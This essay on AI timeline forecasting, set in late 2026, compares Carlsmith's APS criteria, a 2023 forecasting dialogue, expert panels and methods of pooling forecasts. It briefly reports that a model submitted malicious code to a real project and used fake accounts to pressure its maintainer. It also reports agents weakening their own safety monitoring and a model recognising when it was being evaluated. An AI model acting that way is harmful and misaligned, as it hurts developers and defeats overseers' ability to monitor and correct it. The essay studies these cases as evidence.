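In 2021 Carlsmith wrote in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that existing AI systems were lacking in agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. That claim is much harder to defend for the systems of late 2026.

The evidence for advanced capability is strongest in mathematics and hacking. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years found the proof's central construction completely new. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher took 60 hours to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital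 signatures. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, and experts had missed it in two years of review. Carlsmith includes both research and hacking in his list of tasks that bring power.

But Carlsmith also requires the system to automate the task almost fully. A person worked alongside Mythos Preview, and proving a stated conjecture is only part of research. Models are worse at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. So present systems look superhuman at finding flaws in code or ciphers, but not at running a research programme.

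Agentic planning is the easiest property to attribute to current systems. Carlsmith counts a system as a planner if we can predict its behaviour about as well as a person's by assuming that it picks actions for their results. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a startup's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that, during a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, which is hard to describe without referring to a goal and steps towards it.

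Strategic awareness is the most doubtful of the three. The fake accounts suggest some grasp of how to influence people. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports more signs than before that the model could tell when it was being evaluated. This knowledge of its own situation is narrower than knowing what would follow from gaining computing power or resisting shutdown.

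A model can probably answer questions about those things roughly as well as most people. Carlsmith also requires that it use the answers in planning, and the institute's follow-up gives a reason to doubt that models do this. When researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful.

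On a literal reading, the best agents of 2026 are borderline APS systems, and some may already qualify in hacking. Carlsmith deliberately set that threshold low. The precise threshold he favours is much higher, requiring machines that can, without help, do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. No current system comes close to that, so forecasters should say which threshold their dates refer to.

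### What Carlsmith's reviewers expected

Carlsmith put 65% on APS systems becoming feasible before 2070, and twelve reviewers of the report gave their own figures.

| Forecaster | APS systems feasible by 2070 |
|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% |
| Carlsmith, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein, David Thorstad | 75% |
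| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% |
| Nate Soares | 85% |
| First anonymous reviewer | 90% |
| Second anonymous reviewer | above 99% |

The reviewers' median is 70%. (The wording of the last review leaves some doubt about whether its author meant 99%.)

Wallace, a philosopher, suspected that nobody will know how to build APS systems until they understand how an AI's goals and motivations work. If so, a very capable planner with poorly understood goals is unlikely to arrive early. Developers have since built agents that work for days, even though they can't explain much of what the agents do, which counts against his view. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Wallace could still be right about systems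 well above the literal threshold.

Carlsmith's 65% for APS systems rested partly on other forecasts. Cotra's model gave more than 65% for transformative AI by 2070. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI. AI experts surveyed in 2017 gave medians of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the question, for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2066. In the same survey, the figures for full automation of labour by that year were only 3% or 10%. Carlsmith thought any figure below 10% for APS systems would be "weirdly confident".

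Kokotajlo's figure is lower than Soares's, although Kokotajlo's median date was 2030. A forecaster can expect an early arrival and still assign substantial probability to current methods failing and nothing replacing them for decades, which a median alone does not show. An early date also does not imply a high estimate of the danger. Thorstad assigned a probability of 75% to feasibility but about one in five million to Carlsmith's whole argument.

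### Three forecasters in 2023

The 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines* is more useful for finding the sources of disagreement, because all three participants estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

Kokotajlo and Cotra used nearly the same method, starting from the compute a system would need. Kokotajlo's estimate was a few orders of magnitude lower, largely because he expected the system to need little training on long tasks. The rest of the gap between their forecasts came from how much difficulty they expected in building such a system.

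Cotra thought the forecast for 2027 left too little room for Hofstadter's law, which says that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law itself. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans, because people imagine a series of steps and forget what can go wrong, but not to trends. He argued that people don't halve the rate of improvement when they project decades of progress in computer chips. He could picture the necessary steps finishing in 2025 and doubled the wait to get 2027, but saw no reason to add 15 years.

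To test this, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario ending in superintelligence in late 2026. It was a thought experiment that moved somewhat faster than his median forecast. For each stage, each participant gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 if the world reached that stage. By stage 4, millions of people treat an AI agent as a coworker and researchers at the leading companies are about twice as productive. By stage 5, AI does essentially all of one company's AI research.

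| | At the start | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Cotra | 20% | 75% | 87% |
| Erdil | 6% | 30% | 95% |

The scenario dated stage 4 to the third quarter of 2025. In 2026, Kokotajlo thought the world was somewhere between stages 3 and 4. One commenter found that the stages fit fairly well if every wait is 1.7 times longer, which moves the end of the scenario to mid-2028. Erdil did not raise his estimate to 30%, and concluded that he must have imagined something more impressive when he gave that number. Progress had been faster than he expected, at around the 75th to 80th percentile of his 2023 forecast, but not fast enough to justify such a large update. The stages were too vague to hold anyone to a number, as Erdil had warned at the time.

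The participants also disagreed about how much AI systems that work as engineers would speed up research. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, thought an AI version of a remote engineer would let the company find better algorithms about ten times faster. Cotra expected a much smaller speedup at first from a system that looked like an engineer. So far Cotra is closer, since METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has only about doubled in speed.

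Cotra underestimated how quickly AI agents would improve. In a later comment on the dialogue, she wrote that performance on tasks lasting a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected, and that her timelines had become substantially shorter. She had also expected AI to book flights and shop reliably before it could do hour-long programming tasks. The programming ability came first, which fits the view that AI improves fastest where developers can train it directly.

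### Erdil's longer forecast

Erdil gave only a 50% chance that models like Davidson's capture all or most of what matters. If they do, he largely agreed with Cotra. If they don't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

Giving the compute model half weight can move the median from 13 years to 40. If the model gives an 85% chance of automation within 40 years, it contributes 42.5 percentage points at half weight. The other half then needs to give only a 15% chance to bring the total to 50%. Erdil's median is therefore late mostly because he doubts the model. He also gave a one-in-five chance that automation would take more than 175 years.

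Erdil's doubt came partly from a general distrust of arguments with extraordinary conclusions. It also came from his view of transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something quite different. He and Cotra both expected transfer to improve slowly. Cotra thought AI could speed up research without it, since developers can train a model on exactly the work they want done, but Erdil expected poor transfer to make systems keep failing in odd ways when companies tried to use them throughout the economy.

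Some of Erdil's expectations for a typical future can already be checked:

| | Erdil in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP in 5 to 10 years | On trend for 10^28 in 2027 |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps in 5 years | July 2025, under 2 years later |
| Revenue of a single AI company | About $30 billion a year in 10 years | OpenAI at about $50 billion after 3 years |

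(The revenue figure is from Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026.) His forecasts were slightly too low for compute and far too low for mathematics and revenue, so he mainly underestimated how much developers could get out of a given amount of compute. By 2025 he had shortened his median to about 30 years, but no further, because agency and coherence over long tasks seemed to be improving only about as fast as he had expected.

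As a possible test of transfer, the participants discussed whether an AI trained on several kinds of video game could become decent at an entirely new kind within an hour. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would bring his timelines closer to Cotra's. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, is fairly close to this test. Leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). This shouldn't be counted as the full demonstration, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar games the model had practised.

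### What panels of forecasters expect

Surveys pool many people's judgement, so the answer doesn't depend on a single forecasting model. The largest current effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that asks AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters for new predictions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, over the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their predictions.

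The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's AGI forecast from April and May 2026. The panel forecast when a commercially available system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

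The experts' dates assume that the AI arrives this century, a condition readers can easily miss. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that chance falls by 2050, the overall probability is about 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Without the condition, the experts' median would be in the late 2050s. However, their target is far harder to reach than an APS system. An AI that was superhuman at hacking, engineering and persuasion but mediocre at tax advice would not meet the panel's definition.

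The question's wording adds a further delay, because panelists estimated when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and people may argue about that for years after the system arrives. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal criticized an earlier question for asking panelists to predict other panelists' answers. Expecting 30% of colleagues to choose an answer is different from giving that answer a 30% probability. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question mostly avoids this confusion, because majority agreement is a single event to which panelists can assign a probability.

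Definitions matter just as much in surveys of AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two medians from a large 2023 survey. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of labour. Deployment can lag behind capability, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain that way, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. In the previous survey, the first median was 2060, 13 years later than in 2023.

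### How well the panels have done

Forecasting panels have mostly underestimated AI. In the 2022 XPT tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they don't underestimate all technology.

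The newer panel has made similar errors:

- In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports. The test had only 15 problems, though, so 33% means five of them.
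- In spring 2026 experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey had even closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.
- The median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

These results are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to any particular year. A forecaster who is wrong about benchmark scores can still be right that they are weak evidence of whether AI can do whole occupations. Respondents to a 2025 AI Digest survey predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the panel did, and half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecast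 was almost exactly right for machine-learning engineering and advanced mathematics, too high for one programming test and too low for hacking. They expected the leading companies' combined revenue to reach $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion.

Within that group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. Erdil and Lifland could predict identical scores for next year and still disagree by decades about when automation will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

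### The forecasts side by side

Converting a forecast for one target into a forecast for another takes judgement, even when both targets are written out. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it is under a year, 50% under four years and 75% under ten. For APS systems the order may be reversed, since AI has already beaten the best humans in parts of mathematics but still can't do most knowledge jobs.

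Forecasts for economic targets are later still. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* covers five groups, including economists and employees of AI companies. The median respondent in each group expects substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. The most demanding target is AI systems that could sustain themselves if every human died. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks such systems are nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks they may never exist.

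The table also includes a forecast by Sentinel, a forecasting group, of when AI will be much better than the best human at every cognitive task if nobody slows development. No single outcome can refute a median forecast, so the last column lists observations that would undermine the main assumption.

| Forecast | Target | Date | Method | Assumption that matters most | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
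| AI Futures Project (2026) | AI that can replace a company's AI researchers | 2027 | Trends in research automation | The research speed-up keeps growing | A speed-up still below 2 at the end of 2027 |
| METR's trend, extended | Month-long software tasks, 50% success | 2027 to 2028 | Measured task lengths | Doubling continues for much longer tasks | Horizons stuck at a few days through 2028 |
| Kokotajlo (2023) | 99% of remote jobs | 2027 | Compute requirement | A little practice on long tasks is enough | Much more long practice that still leaves agents unreliable |
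| The example, with h = 10 | APS system | Early 2028 | Compute requirement | 10^13 parameters are enough | Well-designed runs above 1.2×10^29 FLOP that fail |
| GATE (2025) | Full automation | 2034 | Compute and economic growth | Investors keep paying for larger runs | Investment that levels off early |
| Cotra (2023) | 99% of remote jobs | 2036 | Compute requirement | Poor learning on the job causes delays | Agents that quickly learn unfamiliar jobs before 2030 |
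| Sentinel | Superhuman at every cognitive task | 2039, if nobody slows down | Pooled judgement | The last human advantages take years to disappear | AI ahead of the best people in most fields by 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Strong professional level in every non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Survey | Some occupations resist for decades | AI at that level in nearly all occupations by the early 2030s |
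| Erdil (2023) | 99% of remote jobs | 2063, later about 2055 | Compute model at half weight | Agency needs more than larger runs | Scaling alone that produces reliable agents for most office work |
| Carlsmith (2021) | APS system feasible | 65% by 2070 | Judgement based on several forecasts | Existing methods can probably scale far enough | Decades of much larger runs without one |

The forecasts differ partly because they have different targets. Those for 2027 and 2028 mostly concern software and AI research, while those after 2035 concern nearly all office work or more. But the table's three forecasts for remote jobs share a target and still span 36 years, because they rest on different assumptions about how well success in training carries over to unfamiliar work.

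### Combining methods without double counting

The methods that give dates around 2027 and 2028 share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The AI Futures Project's original model uses METR's time horizons to set its compute requirement, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Those horizons have grown partly because training compute has, and panelists have seen METR's charts too. Carlsmith's 65% and Kokotajlo's forecast both drew on Cotra's model.

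Forecasters also revise their dates in the same direction at around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks well-known forecasters. Only one of them moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. They were presumably reacting to the same few models, and perhaps to each other.

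Counting the same data more than once can greatly change a combined estimate. Suppose METR's data are three times as likely if APS systems arrive by 2030 as if they arrive later. Someone who starts at even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75%. If that person also counts a model built on the data and a forecast from a panel that had seen the data as separate evidence, each equally strong, the odds become 27 to 1, or 96%, without any new information.

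For forecasts with equally large errors, there is a rough correction. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, the forecasts are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is surely high for methods that use the same measurements.

A forecaster can convert every forecast to one target, group those that rest on the same evidence, and weight the groups instead of the individual forecasts. Suppose measured trends imply an 80% chance of APS systems by the end of 2030, compute requirements 40% and panels 20%. Weighting the three groups equally gives 47%. Counting two more 80% forecasts based on the same trends separately would raise the average to 60%. Averaging probabilities instead of dates also avoids a middle year that neither near-term nor later forecasters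 expect.

Choosing the weights is harder, because forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks in the XPT results. On the questions that have resolved, simple extrapolation did at least as well as individual forecasters, which supports giving measured trends most of the weight for the next year or two. Forecasts for the 2030s and beyond also depend on judging how long the trends will last and whether they measure the right thing, and forecasters have no track record yet on either judgement.
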